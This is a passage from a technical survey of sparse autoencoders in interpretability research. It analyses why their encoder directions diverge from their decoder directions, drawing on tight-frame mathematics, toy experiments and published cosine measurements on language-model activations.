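| French | 0.6 (Spanish), 0 (legal) | (0.82, −0.24) | 0.96 | 18% |
| Spanish | 0.6 (French), −0.8 (legal) | (0.30, 0.40) | 1.00 | 50% |
| Legal language | 0 (French), −0.8 (Spanish) | (0.24, −0.68) | 0.94 | 32% |

The Spanish latent has the largest overlaps and the most interference, yet its encoder and decoder directions are parallel. Tilting the encoder slightly to lower its response to French makes its response to legal language more negative, and the two effects on the error offset each other. The French latent's encoder does tilt, but much less than the dual direction, which had a cosine of 0.8. A latent can therefore have large overlaps and a lot of interference even when the gap between its encoder and decoder directions is small.

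### When the best encoder does not tilt

The offset in the Spanish example holds for every latent when the features are spread evenly over the space. Mathematically, this means that

DDᵀ = (m/n) I

A set of directions with this property is a tight frame. If the features are also uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cov(x) is proportional to the identity matrix. The formula then gives w_i = (n/m) d_i, so every encoder direction is parallel to its decoder direction. The pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks is a tight frame. Each feature has overlaps of 0.31 with two others and −0.81 with the remaining two, but its best linear encoder is still 0.4 times its decoder direction. Superposition alone therefore does not force a gap between encoder and decoder directions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes the related point that cross-gains reach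 their minimum when the encoder and decoder matrices are the same tight frame.

The factor of 0.4 matters when comparing tied and untied SAEs. Shi and colleagues show that for uncorrelated features with equal variance in a tight frame, a tied encoder of length 1 has m/n times the squared error of the best untied linear encoder. For the pentagon, the ratio is 2.5. The two encoders have the same directions, so the untied encoder's whole advantage comes from its shorter length. Better performance after untying is therefore evidence that encoder directions have tilted only if the tied encoder was also free to change its length.

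Three kinds of unevenness make the best linear encoder tilt.

One cause of the gap between encoder and decoder directions is geometric. If more features point into one part of the space than another, activations vary more there. Suppose activations have variance 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and a feature's decoder direction is (1, 1)/√2. The encoder formula divides each coordinate by the variance along that axis, which gives an encoder direction along (0.25, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.86. The calculation doesn't require any other feature to overlap strongly with this one.

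Unequal frequency has a similar effect, since a rare feature that appears at a fixed strength has a variance roughly proportional to its frequency. Take three features A, B and C at 120 degrees to one another, which form a tight frame. If A has variance 4 and the others have variance 1, the best encoder for B has a cosine of 0.94 with B's decoder direction. Compared with using the decoder direction itself, this encoder changes the response to A from −0.5 to −0.2 and the response to C from −0.5 to −0.8, relative to the response to B. It reduces interference from the common feature but increases interference from the rare one. Frequency can therefore affect the best encoder even without noise when features outnumber dimensions, which it did not do for independent features.

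Correlation between features changes both Cov(x) and Cov(x, z_i). If A, B and C have equal variance but B and C have a correlation of 0.5, the cosine for B is 0.99, so the tilt is slight. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated so that their strengths vary in only a few independent ways, interference can line up with the signal instead of obscuring it. If they vary in no more than n independent ways, a linear encoder can in principle read all m features exactly. WᵀD still cannot be the identity, but it only has to act like the identity on the combinations of features that occur.

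For uncorrelated features, the spread of variances in Cov(x) limits how far the best linear encoder can tilt. If the largest variance in any direction is κ times the smallest, the cosine cannot fall below 2√κ/(1 + κ). The median of 0.5 that Nanda reported would require κ of at least 14. Anyone with the activations can calculate κ. A large κ only makes such a low cosine possible, and whether a latent reaches it depends on the direction of d_i.

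Whitening removes this source of tilt. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) multiplies activation vectors by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix before training, so that their covariance becomes the identity. In the whitened space, the best linear encoder for an uncorrelated feature is parallel to the feature's direction, however many other features overlap with it. Any gap that remains in an SAE trained on whitened activations must have another cause, such as correlated features, the nonlinearity or imperfect training.

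The directions in published dictionaries are not evenly spread. Borobia and colleagues examined 24 released SAE decoders and 16 released weight matrices from a language model's MLP layers. For each matrix, they calculated the smallest average squared cross-gain that any linear encoder could achieve. This was 1.0055 to 1.2018 times the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 1.0005 times for random matrices of the same shapes. None of the 40 matrices was a tight frame of unit-length directions, which would reach the minimum exactly. SAEs trained on a randomly initialised copy of one of the language models had ratios of only 1.0038 to 1.0065, which suggests that most of the unevenness comes from what the model has learned. These ratios do not predict encoder–decoder cosines. Some uneven dictionaries also reach the minimum, and the calculation does not account for how often latents fire.

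### Where the linear formula stops being reliable

The covariance formula is a guide to which way an encoder might tilt, but it is not a theorem about SAEs, because their encoders include a ReLU or another nonlinearity and their training does not reveal the true strengths. Shi and colleagues give a simple case where the nonlinearity makes a large difference. Two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. The best linear encoder explains half the variance of each, however rare they are. An encoder with a ReLU explains 99 percent if each feature is present independently on 1 percent of inputs, because it sets the negative reading from the opposite feature to zero.

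A ReLU can also make tilting the encoder harmless. If A, B and C have equal variance and only one of them appears at a time, the decoder direction for A gives a reading of −0.5 on B and C, which the ReLU removes. Any encoder direction within 30 degrees of it works equally well once its length is adjusted, because the readings on B and C are still zero or negative. The reconstruction loss is zero throughout this range, so training could stop at any cosine between 0.87 and 1. A gap of this size could therefore be left over from initialisation and not reduce interference at all.

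*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses ReLU encoders more generally. It proves that when features form opposite pairs or polygons, an encoder that projects onto the true feature directions minimises the reconstruction loss. The paper's SAEs have tied weights, so an untied encoder might still do better in these cases. The paper proves the same result for extremely sparse features whose overlaps are zero or negative. In that limit, almost every non-zero input contains only one feature, and the tied SAE reconstructs it perfectly, so untying the weights cannot improve the reconstruction.

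Performance gets worse when features appear together. In one of Cui and colleagues' examples, three features at 120 degrees have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and the tied encoder returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Only part of this error is an amortisation gap. Equal strengths on all three features cancel out, so subtracting 0.3 from each gives strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 with exactly the same activation vector. Sparse coding would find these smaller values, and no encoder could recover the missing 0.3 from the activation vector.

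### The balance inside an active set

The covariance formula averages over all inputs. Costa and Tolooshams look instead at a latent on the inputs where it fires. They assume a fixed active set, so their analysis holds only as long as no latent switches on or off. The activation of each active latent is then simply w_i · x + b_i. If r is the residual, the part of x missing from the reconstruction, then x = z_1 d_1 + … + z_m d_m + r. Substituting this into the activation gives Costa and Tolooshams' balance identity:

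0 = (w_i · d_i − 1) z_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i · d_j) z_j + b_i + w_i · r

Its four terms are:

- Self-response mismatch, (w_i · d_i − 1) z_i: the error that arises when the encoder does not read 1 on the latent's own decoder direction.
- Incoming cross-talk, Σ (w_i · d_j) z_j: what the other active latents add to the reading.
- Bias, b_i: the same for every input.
- Residual coupling, w_i · r: the encoder's response to whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

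The identity holds for every active latent, good or bad, because it only rearranges the definition of the activation. It is useful for finding out where interference goes. For example, when tied French and Spanish latents without biases receive the mixed phrase (1.6, 0.8), both activations are 1.6, so the reconstruction is (2.56, 1.28) and the residual is (−0.96, −0.48). For the French latent, the self-response mismatch and bias are zero, so only the residual coupling of −0.96 offsets the cross-talk of 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96, and the interference becomes reconstruction error.

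Costa and Tolooshams then assume that the activations are optimal for the active set, which makes the residual perpendicular to every active decoder direction. A tied latent then has no residual coupling, so something else must compensate for the cross-talk. They derive four ways to do this by starting with tied, unit-length directions and no bias, then relaxing one restriction at a time.

With no restriction relaxed, the decoder directions themselves have to change. If the strengths in an active set vary independently enough, the identity can hold on every input only if the active decoder directions are orthogonal. Training pushes in the same direction. For two latents with overlap ρ that are active on the same input, a small gradient step of size η followed by rescaling to length 1 changes ρ² by about

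−4ηρ² ‖z_i d_i − z_j d_j‖²

which is never positive. The pressure acts directly only when both latents are active, so pairs that seldom fire together can keep large overlaps. In the French and Spanish example, the French latent could move to (0.8, −0.6), which is orthogonal to Spanish. The two latents would then reconstruct every mixture of French and Spanish perfectly, and their encoder–decoder cosines would be 1. But the French decoder direction would have a cosine of only 0.8 with the true French direction, and the Spanish latent would still read 0.6 on a French novel. Interference would have created a gap between the decoder and the feature instead of between the encoder and the decoder.

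Adding a bias allows the latent to subtract its average cross-talk:

b_i = −Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) E[z_j | i active]

where E[z_j | i active] is the average activation of latent j when latent i fires. This correction is right on average but wrong whenever the other latents are stronger or weaker than usual.

If the encoder can instead change its length while still pointing along d_i, the predicted length, or gain, is

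α_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} (d_i · d_j) E[z_j | i active] / E[z_i | i active])

The gain should be below 1 when cross-talk is positive and above 1 when it is negative. Changing the gain rescales the latent's response to its own feature along with the interference.

A separate encoder direction can change the cross-gains themselves. The ideal encoder direction is the dual direction for the active set. The table compares these corrections for French at strength 1, assuming that French and Spanish both average 1 when the French latent fires.

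| Correction | Spanish absent | Spanish at 1 | Spanish at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| Bias of −0.6 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 |
| Gain of 0.625 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Encoder direction (1, −0.75) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three corrections work when Spanish is at its average strength, but only the separate direction works at other strengths. That direction would stop working if legal language appeared as well. A trained encoder can combine several corrections, so finding a bias or a reduced gain does not rule out a tilt.

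For untied SAEs, Costa and Tolooshams predict that cross-gains are close to zero for pairs of latents that are often strongly active together, even when their decoder directions overlap positively. This is narrower than the prediction from exact cancellation, which applies to overlapping features however rarely they occur together. Costa and Tolooshams tested their narrower prediction on SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model.

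The balance identity provides little information about alternating interference, where an overlapping feature is present but the latent's own feature is absent. This interference determines whether the latent fires, whereas the analysis takes the active set as given. If a Spanish novel makes the French latent fire, the false activation enters the identity like any other z_i, and the identity can still hold exactly. Small cross-gains among co-active latents would therefore support interference suppression within active sets, but would not show that the encoder activates the right latents.

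## Checking the explanation on small models with known features

Nobody knows the true feature directions of a language model, so researchers cannot directly check which features the encoder directions of an SAE trained on one avoid. They can check this on synthetic activations, which they generate from feature directions they choose. A toy test is to train SAEs on this data and compare the encoder and decoder weights with the chosen directions.

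### Building the test

The experimenter gives each feature a unit vector, a probability of firing and a distribution of strengths, then adds up the vectors of the features that fire on each input. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) controls co-activation by drawing correlated normal variables, one per feature, and letting a feature fire when its variable exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold makes a feature rarer, and raising the correlation between two features' variables makes them fire together more often. Neither changes the feature vectors, so a test can vary co-activation separately from how much the vectors overlap.

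Toy generators often make interference suppression harder to test by adjusting random feature directions to be as orthogonal as possible, which they do by minimising the sum of squared overlaps. When features outnumber dimensions, that sum is smallest for a tight frame, where the best linear encoder directions need not differ from the decoder directions. *SynthSAEBench* runs 100 steps of this adjustment on 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, after which a feature's largest overlap averages about 0.15. A better test of whether encoders avoid overlapping features would place some features close together and leave others without close neighbours as controls.

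The SAE should have one latent per feature. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. With two latents, the SAE recovered both features even when their firing was correlated or anti-correlated. With one latent and anti-correlated firing, the encoder and decoder directions both included a negative component of the feature without a latent. Because the two directions shifted together, having too few latents can move them away from the true features without creating much of a gap between encoder and decoder.

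The number of active latents also has to match the average number of active features in the data. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) used 50 orthogonal features with correlated firing, of which 11 were active on an average input. Its SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features exactly, while SAEs with 5 or 18 mixed features together. With 5 active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a reference SAE whose encoder and decoder were both set to the true directions. Minimising reconstruction error therefore favoured mixed features over the true ones. Setting the encoder to the true directions is ideal here only because the features were orthogonal. With overlapping features, the reference should combine the true decoder with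 the best encoder for it.

When there are fewer features than dimensions, the unused dimensions can create a gap between the encoder and decoder directions that has no function. Plain gradient descent changes an encoder direction only by adding multiples of the inputs, so any part of the starting direction outside the span of the features stays there and lowers the encoder–decoder cosine. In this case, we should project both directions onto the features' span before comparing them.

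Some experimenters let a small network learn the feature directions instead of choosing the directions themselves. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* reports that incomplete training can then look like superposition. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension. Yet in a network that had not finished training, about 82 percent of the features appeared to be in superposition when each was absent from 99 percent of inputs.

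A useful first step is to fix the decoder at the true directions and train only the encoder, as O'Neill and colleagues did in one experiment. Any tilt in the encoder directions then comes from the encoder's task, not from errors in the decoder. The next step is to train the decoder too and compare a tied SAE, a tied SAE whose encoder can change length, and an untied SAE. Some untied runs should start with the encoder at the decoder directions and others with it at random directions, to test whether the loss determines the gap. The loss does not determine the gap if runs reach the same loss with different cosines between encoder and decoder directions.

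To score the result, we pair latents with features one to one, maximizing the total cosine between decoder and true directions. We then measure interference directly by dividing each latent's cross-gains from the true features by its response to its own feature. We also use precision and recall to measure whether the latent fires on the right inputs, which we can't tell from the encoder–decoder cosine.

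### A worked example with three features

Take three features in two dimensions, with exactly one active on each input, and an SAE with a ReLU and no bias. If the features are 120 degrees apart, the ReLU removes all the interference. A tied encoder is then exact at every feature strength, so untying the weights cannot improve it.

If the features are instead at 0, 40 and 200 degrees, features 1 and 2 overlap by 0.77, and feature 3 overlaps with each of them by −0.94. The ReLU still removes the negative readings from feature 3, but projecting onto d_1 gives 0.77 when only feature 2 is present.

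For latent 1 to be exact, w_1 must be less than 90 degrees from feature 1 and at least 90 degrees from features 2 and 3. Only directions between −70 and −50 degrees satisfy this. The one closest to d_1 lies at −50 degrees, and scaling it to read 1 on feature 1 gives

w_1 = (1, −1.19)

The closest exact encoder direction for feature 1 has a cosine of cos 50° = 0.64 with d_1. By the same argument, the closest one for feature 2 is at 90 degrees, and its cosine with d_2 is also 0.64. The encoder direction for feature 3 can match d_3 exactly, with a cosine of 1.0, because d_3 already gives negative readings on both other features.

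These cosines are upper limits. Latent 1 is equally exact anywhere between −70 and −50 degrees, where its cosine ranges from 0.34 to 0.64. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the covariance formula for the best linear encoder gives a direction within this range, at −57 degrees, with a cosine of 0.55. An encoder that starts at d_1 would probably stop near −50 degrees, because the interference from feature 2 disappears there and turning further would not make the latent more exact.

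A tied encoder can also separate features 1 and 2 if it has a bias and can change its length. Requiring a reading of 1 on feature 1 and 0 on feature 2, both at strength 1, gives two equations:

gain + bias = 1

0.766 × gain + bias = 0

The solution is a gain of 4.27 and a bias of −3.27. The table compares latent 1's activation under this encoder, the plain tied encoder, and the encoder with a separate direction at −50 degrees.

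| Input | Correct value | Tied, no bias | Tied, gain 4.27, bias −3.27 | Separate direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feature 1 at 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Feature 1 at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.14 | 1.5 |
| Feature 2 at 1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 2 at 1.5 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.64 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 at 1 | 1 | 1.77 | 4.27 | 1 |
| Features 1 and 3 at 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.47 |

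The gain and bias work only at the strength for which we chose them. At strength 0.7, the latent does not fire on feature 1. At strength 1.5, feature 2 makes it fire more strongly than feature 1 does at strength 1. The separate direction is right at every strength as long as only one feature is active at a time. A toy test in which every feature always fires at strength 1 would not show this advantage.

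A JumpReLU threshold on the plain tied encoder separates features 1 and 2 without distorting their strengths, but only if feature 2's maximum strength is less than 1.31 times feature 1's minimum strength. TopK with k = 1 does this at every strength, even with tied weights, because the correct latent always has the largest projection.

The last row of the table shows the error that can result from using the same encoder direction for every input. When features 1 and 3 are both active, feature 3 contributes −0.53 to latent 1, and the reading drops to 0.47. Turning w_1 to −70 degrees would restore it to 1, but features 1 and 2 together would then give a reading of 0. The better direction depends on which pair occurs more often. Co-activation can therefore determine where in the range the encoder ends up, and the cosine of latent 1 could be as low as 0.34 without any change in the overlaps.

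An encoder can give more accurate feature readings and still produce a worse reconstruction. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they nearly cancel, and the activation vector has a squared length of 0.12. The squared reconstruction error is 0.23 with the three separate encoder directions described above and 0.11 with the plain tied encoder, even though the tied encoder's reading of feature 1 is less accurate. Since training minimises reconstruction error, frequent inputs of this kind could pull the encoder away from the directions that detect features most accurately.

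If the decoder is also trained, a tied SAE can move its decoder directions apart, as in the French and Spanish example. Putting latent 2 at 90 degrees instead of 40 gives perfect reconstruction when the features appear one at a time. But latent 2 then has a cosine of 0.64 with feature 2, and latent 1 also fires on feature 2. When feature 2 has strength 1, the total activation is 1.41, compared with 1 for the untied SAE with the true decoder directions, so an L1 penalty favours the untied solution.

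### What published toy experiments found

When features neither overlap nor depend on one another, SAEs can learn them almost perfectly. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* (2024), a blog post, used four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with strength 1. The features fired independently, one on 25 percent of inputs and the others on 5 percent each. After 100 million training inputs, an untied SAE with four latents had one latent per feature. Its decoder directions matched the true ones, and each encoder direction responded only to its own feature. The interference account predicts no gap between encoder and decoder directions in this case, but so does any account that attributes the gap to overlap or dependence between features.

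The post then put ten features into nine dimensions and adjusted them to be as orthogonal as possible, which left overlaps of about ±0.1. In this run, feature 1 fired only when feature 0 did, which causes feature absorption. The untied encoder direction for feature 0 strongly avoided features 2 to 9. The post suggests that this happened because it made the absorption cleaner, although the pattern looks like interference suppression.

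The geometry of this set-up makes interference suppression hard to separate from absorption. Ten evenly spread directions in nine dimensions all have overlaps of 1/9 or −1/9, which fits the reported values, and they add up to zero once some of them are reversed. A direction perpendicular to features 2 to 9 must therefore respond to feature 1 as strongly as to feature 0, with the same or opposite sign. If the signs are opposite, the latent is zero when both features are present, as it is under absorption. Such a direction has a cosine of 0.75 with feature 0. A single tilt could therefore both cancel eight overlapping features and produce the absorption, and we could not tell from its size which of these effects caused it.

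The obvious control is to let all ten features fire independently, but the post does not report such a run. It would also be a weak test, because tilting a linear encoder's directions away from the decoder's helps little when the features are evenly spread. A tied SAE recovered all ten feature directions in the original run, though its reconstruction error was no longer zero.

On a larger scale, SAEs can miss many features even when the features fire independently. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark by Korznikov and colleagues with independently drawn directions, in which the SAEs had the right number of latents and the right sparsity. The SAEs recovered 7 to 43 percent of the features, depending on the design. Shi and colleagues warn against comparing such percentages across benchmarks, because benchmarks use different data and rules for matching latents to features.

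*SynthSAEBench* gives a clearer idea of how much better the encoders could be. It trains SAEs with 4,096 latents on 16,384 features with correlations and hierarchies. The best SAE reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the true labels reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. A probe has the same form as one row of an SAE encoder, a direction plus a bias, so a linear encoder could detect these features better than the trained ones did. But the SAEs had only a quarter as many latents as features, and the resulting mixing of features may account for much of the difference.

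The benchmark also varied feature strengths, with results that fit the worked example. Making strengths more variable improved the match between decoder directions and true features but lowered every SAE's F1 score. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute the lower scores to weak firings, which are hard to distinguish from interference. The benchmark's scores measure decoder directions and firing but not encoder directions, so they do not show whether encoder directions tilted further in response.

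More overlap also made most SAEs reconstruct worse. The exception was MP-SAE, which subtracts one latent's contribution before choosing the next. When the researchers lowered the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, its reconstructions improved, but its decoder directions and detection got worse. Better handling of interference within an input therefore does not ensure that an SAE learns the true features, and can even help it reconstruct inputs with the wrong ones.

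### Correlation and the shape of superposition

All these experiments fix the feature directions in advance. A network that learns its own directions may arrange them according to which features fire together, so that overlap and co-activation are no longer independent. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* tested this with small tied autoencoders that compressed 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, a network with a ReLU arranged the features in a circle, with correlated features next to each other. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. With twelve, each feature had its own dimension.

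The same paper then used real text, training networks to compress lists that recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage of Wikipedia. Related words clustered when the network had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights. "December" pointed in a similar direction to "Christmas", so the presence of "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas".

An SAE encoder needs no tilt for opposite pairs when only one feature of each pair is active, whereas clusters produce positive readings that a ReLU does not remove. But clustered words tend to occur together, so the best linear detector cancels less of their overlap in noisy activations. A toy test should therefore include close pairs that fire together and close pairs that do not. If encoders respond only to overlap, both kinds of pair should show similar gaps.

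### Whether toy models are too symmetric

In the comments on the 2024 post, its author asked whether untied weights find better representations than tied ones for any pattern of feature firing. Callum McDougall, who works on teaching material for the AI safety training programme ARENA, did not know of a specific example, but thought that toy models of superposition often have "too much symmetry and not enough complexity" for untied weights to be useful, so tying them fixes many problems. If so, the success of tied SAEs in toy models would be poor evidence that real SAEs don't need separate encoder directions.

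Work on the toy networks supports this concern. Elhage and colleagues found that features with equal importance and sparsity settle into regular shapes, and that making the features unequal distorts those shapes until they suddenly change into others. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition in real networks to be uneven.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) also had to abandon the standard set-up to reproduce their observation in a language model that connections caused by interference can be as large as meaningful ones. The standard network only has to return its input, so one matrix can both store and read the features. They replaced this task with a random function that treats features differently, which required separate matrices for storing and reading. In another experiment, they used two groups of 100 features, where features from different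 groups were never active together. The weights between features in different groups varied more than those within a group, and some were strongly negative. The results show how much of the usual regularity comes from giving every feature the same role, although these matrices belong to the network rather than to an SAE.

The three-feature example is the kind of case requested in the post. It differs from the symmetric arrangement only in the angles between the features, and it does not need correlated strengths or a hierarchy. When the features appear one at a time with variable strengths, a ReLU encoder with separate directions can read all three exactly, but a tied encoder using the true decoder directions cannot. Two features that overlap strongly but rarely fire together are also realistic, since Bricken and colleagues found latents of this kind for base64 text.

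On the inputs in this example, tied weights are just as good as untied ones for a TopK autoencoder with k = 1, so any advantage from untying them in that design would have to come from inputs with several active features.

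## Measuring encoder–decoder similarity in a trained autoencoder

For latent i of a trained SAE, the encoder–decoder cosine is

c_i = (w_i · d_i) / (‖w_i‖ ‖d_i‖)

Computing the cosine similarity between each latent's encoder and decoder directions requires only the weights and takes seconds. But the result depends on the coordinates, which latents we include, and what we compare the cosines with.

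### Preparing the weights

Many training scripts rescale activations before passing them to the SAE. Dividing every activation vector by the same number leaves all cosines unchanged, but dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation does not. Suppose the SAE receives Ax instead of x, where A is an invertible matrix, and learns an encoder direction w′ and a decoder direction d′. For the original activations, the encoder direction is Aᵀw′, because w′ · Ax = Aᵀw′ · x. The decoder direction is A⁻¹d′, because we multiply the reconstruction by A⁻¹ to undo the rescaling.

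For example, suppose A halves the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. In the scaled space, a tied latent with encoder and decoder directions along (1, 1) has a cosine of 1. In the original space, its encoder direction is along (0.5, 1) and its decoder direction is along (2, 1), so the cosine is 0.8.

We should undo the scaling before comparing SAEs with one another. The scaled coordinates are usually better for testing the interference account, because training computes the squared error in those coordinates and the dual directions depend on how we measure error. The dot products between encoder and decoder directions are the same in both coordinate systems, since Aᵀw′ · A⁻¹d′ = w′ · d′.

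For SAEs whose decoder directions do not have length 1, we divide each d_i by its length and multiply w_i and b_i by that length. This rescaling makes the cross-gains of different latents comparable and does not change c_i. Some SAEs subtract the decoder bias from x before encoding, which is equivalent to changing b_i.

### Choosing which latents to include

A latent that never fires contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the cosine between its encoder and decoder directions mostly reflects where training left them when it stopped firing. We should leave such latents out, but how many there are depends on how rarely a latent must fire to count as dead. Zhang and Wang counted dead latents in 610 SAEs of seven designs, using about 122,000 tokens. Almost every latent fired at least once. When they counted a latent as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a thousand, the typical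 share of dead latents was near zero for one design and as high as 80 percent for others.

The sample must also be large enough to measure how often rare latents fire. If firings are independent, a latent that fires on one token in 100,000 has an 89 percent chance of never firing in 12,000 tokens and a 30 percent chance of never firing in 122,000. In a million tokens, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 fires about 100 times, which is enough to estimate its frequency to within roughly 10 percent.

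For the latents that remain, we should report the median, the quartiles and a histogram. A mean of 0.6 could come from an SAE where c_i is near 0.6 for every latent, or from one where it is 0.3 for half the latents and 0.9 for the other half. The second case would suggest two kinds of latent, whose gaps perhaps have different causes. Plotting c_i against firing frequency can show whether latents that rarely fire make up one of the groups.

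An average similarity weighted by activation is also useful, because a few latents can account for much of an SAE's output. For SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 latents in Zhang and Wang's benchmark, the ten latents that fired most often supplied a median of 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input.

### Random vectors and starting points

The cosine between two independent random directions in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, or 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions. A cosine near 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions is therefore far above chance, and shows that the two are clearly related.

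A stricter baseline pairs each encoder direction with the decoder direction of another latent, chosen at random. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even the directions of unrelated latents may be somewhat similar. If mismatched pairs have an average cosine of 0.1, for instance, some of the similarity in matched pairs is not specific to the individual latent.

Comparing c_i with 1 can also mislead if training stops early. Many SAEs, including those of Gao and colleagues and those in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, start with parallel encoder and decoder directions. Stopping early makes the gap look too small in these SAEs and too large in SAEs that start with random directions, so two SAEs may have the same median c_i even though it was falling in one and rising in the other.

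Latents with the most interference to cancel may also take the longest to cancel it. Suppose the strengths of French and Spanish are uncorrelated with variance 1, their directions d_1 and d_2 have an overlap of r, and we train the French encoder by gradient descent to predict the strength of French. The encoder's distance from the dual direction shrinks at a rate proportional to 1 + r along d_1 + d_2 and 1 − r along d_1 − d_2. The factor 1 − r falls from 0.4 at an overlap of 0.6 to 0.1 at an overlap of 0.9.

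If the encoder starts at d_1 and the overlap is 0.6, the cosine falls to 0.94 when the slower part of the distance has shrunk by a third, to 0.82 when it has shrunk by 86 percent, and eventually to 0.80. The optimisers used for real SAEs change these rates, but the example shows how a short training run could leave the cosine too high for the latents with the largest overlaps, which would weaken the relation that the interference account predicts.

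Measuring the median encoder–decoder similarity at saved checkpoints can show whether it is still changing at the end of training. If it is, the median partly reflects training length. Resampling complicates this further because it gives rarely firing latents new weights during training, so latents in the same SAE have trained for different lengths of time. Nanda re-initialised such latents every 120 million tokens.

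### Published measurements

Few researchers have published encoder–decoder cosines, especially for SAEs trained on the residual stream. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, measured them for two public collections of SAEs, and Zhang and Wang (2026) measured them for several more. R_i² is the share of a decoder direction's squared length that lies in the span of the other active latents' decoder directions. The last column of the table shows how large R_i² would have to be for exact cancellation to produce each cosine.

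| Source | Activations and SAEs | Cosine | R_i² required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | MLP activations of a one-layer model, without ultra-rare latents | Median 0.5 | 0.75 |
| *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* | Text embeddings of paper abstracts, TopK with k = 64 and 9,216 latents | Mean 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Liu and Deng | Residual stream of Gemma-2-9B, all layers | Mean about 0.8 | 0.36 |
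| Liu and Deng | The same, early layers | About 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Zhang and Wang | Several collections of SAEs on small and medium-sized models | Medians from 0.64 to 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.17 |

Nanda trained an SAE on the 2,048 MLP neurons of a one-layer GELU model. The cosines between its encoder and decoder directions had a large peak near 0.5 and a smaller one near 0.75, which Nanda could not explain. If cancellation were exact, the smaller peak would correspond to an R_i² of 0.44.

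The model's output weights compress the 2,048 neurons into 512 dimensions, so three quarters of the activation space has no effect on the rest of the model. Both encoder and decoder directions had large components in this unused part. To measure how much of the gap affects the rest of the model, one could project both directions onto the part that the output weights use and recalculate the cosine.

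The median of 0.5 excludes the roughly 60 percent of latents that fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Among these ultra-rare latents, 97.5 percent had an encoder direction with a cosine above 0.95 to the group's average encoder direction, but their decoder directions had little in common. If the decoder directions were scattered like random vectors, including these latents would have lowered the median to about 0.02.

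Interference suppression does not explain a shared encoder direction, because latents that cancel each other's features need different encoder directions. Suppose latents i and j both project onto the same direction u. Latent i is unaffected by feature j only if u · d_j is zero, but then latent j cannot detect feature j either.

Nanda found almost the same shared direction after training with another random seed, with a cosine of 0.96 between the two averages. The direction seems to depend on the model's activations rather than on chance in SAE training. When Nanda forced the weights to stay orthogonal to this direction, a new group of ultra-rare latents formed along a different one. Removing the group lowered the reconstruction score only from 92 to 91 percent.

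One reader of the replication suggested that these latents were dying. The L1 penalty would push their encoder directions towards firing less, while the reconstruction error would push their decoder directions towards adding less error when they fired. Nothing would keep the two directions similar. If so, the latents should have become steadily rarer, but late in Nanda's run they became more frequent. The pattern is also not universal, since a later run on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model produced dead latents but few ultra-rare ones.

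**Text embeddings.** *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* trained an SAE on embeddings of about 153,000 abstracts of machine-learning papers. The SAE had no dead latents at the end of training, so the mean cosine of 0.57 covers the whole dictionary. Training ran for about 13,200 steps of 1,024 abstracts, or roughly 88 passes through the data. The cosines began at 1, so training moved the encoder and decoder directions apart. The embeddings were standardised first, and if this was done separately for each coordinate, the 0.57 applies to directions in the scaled space.

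The same work compared each latent's encoder–decoder cosine with its greatest overlap with any other latent. It found a slight negative correlation, which it interprets as a sign that latents with close neighbours need more distinct encoder directions. The interference account also predicts a negative correlation, but the greatest overlap is a poor substitute for R_i² because it ignores whether the two latents fire together and misses groups of moderately overlapping neighbours. A single co-active neighbour would need an overlap of 0.82 to produce a cosine of 0.57. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for the account, and its small size is not strong evidence against it.

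How often related latents fire together can also differ between SAEs of the same design. Each of the paper's latent families has a general latent and several specific ones. In the astronomy SAE with k = 64, general latents typically fired with their specific relatives about seven times as often as those relatives fired with one another. In the machine-learning SAE, the ratio was 1.2. So the same overlaps could lead to very different sets of active latents.

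**Residual stream.** Liu and Deng measured the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder directions to find out whether the two carry separate information about the latent's function. They compared encoder directions with the model's input token embeddings, and decoder directions with the weights that turn activations into predictions of the next token. For Gemma-2-9B, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs. The cosine averaged about 0.8 overall but only about 0.55 in early layers. If interference suppression caused that difference, latents in early layers should overlap more with the latents they fire with than latents in later layers do.

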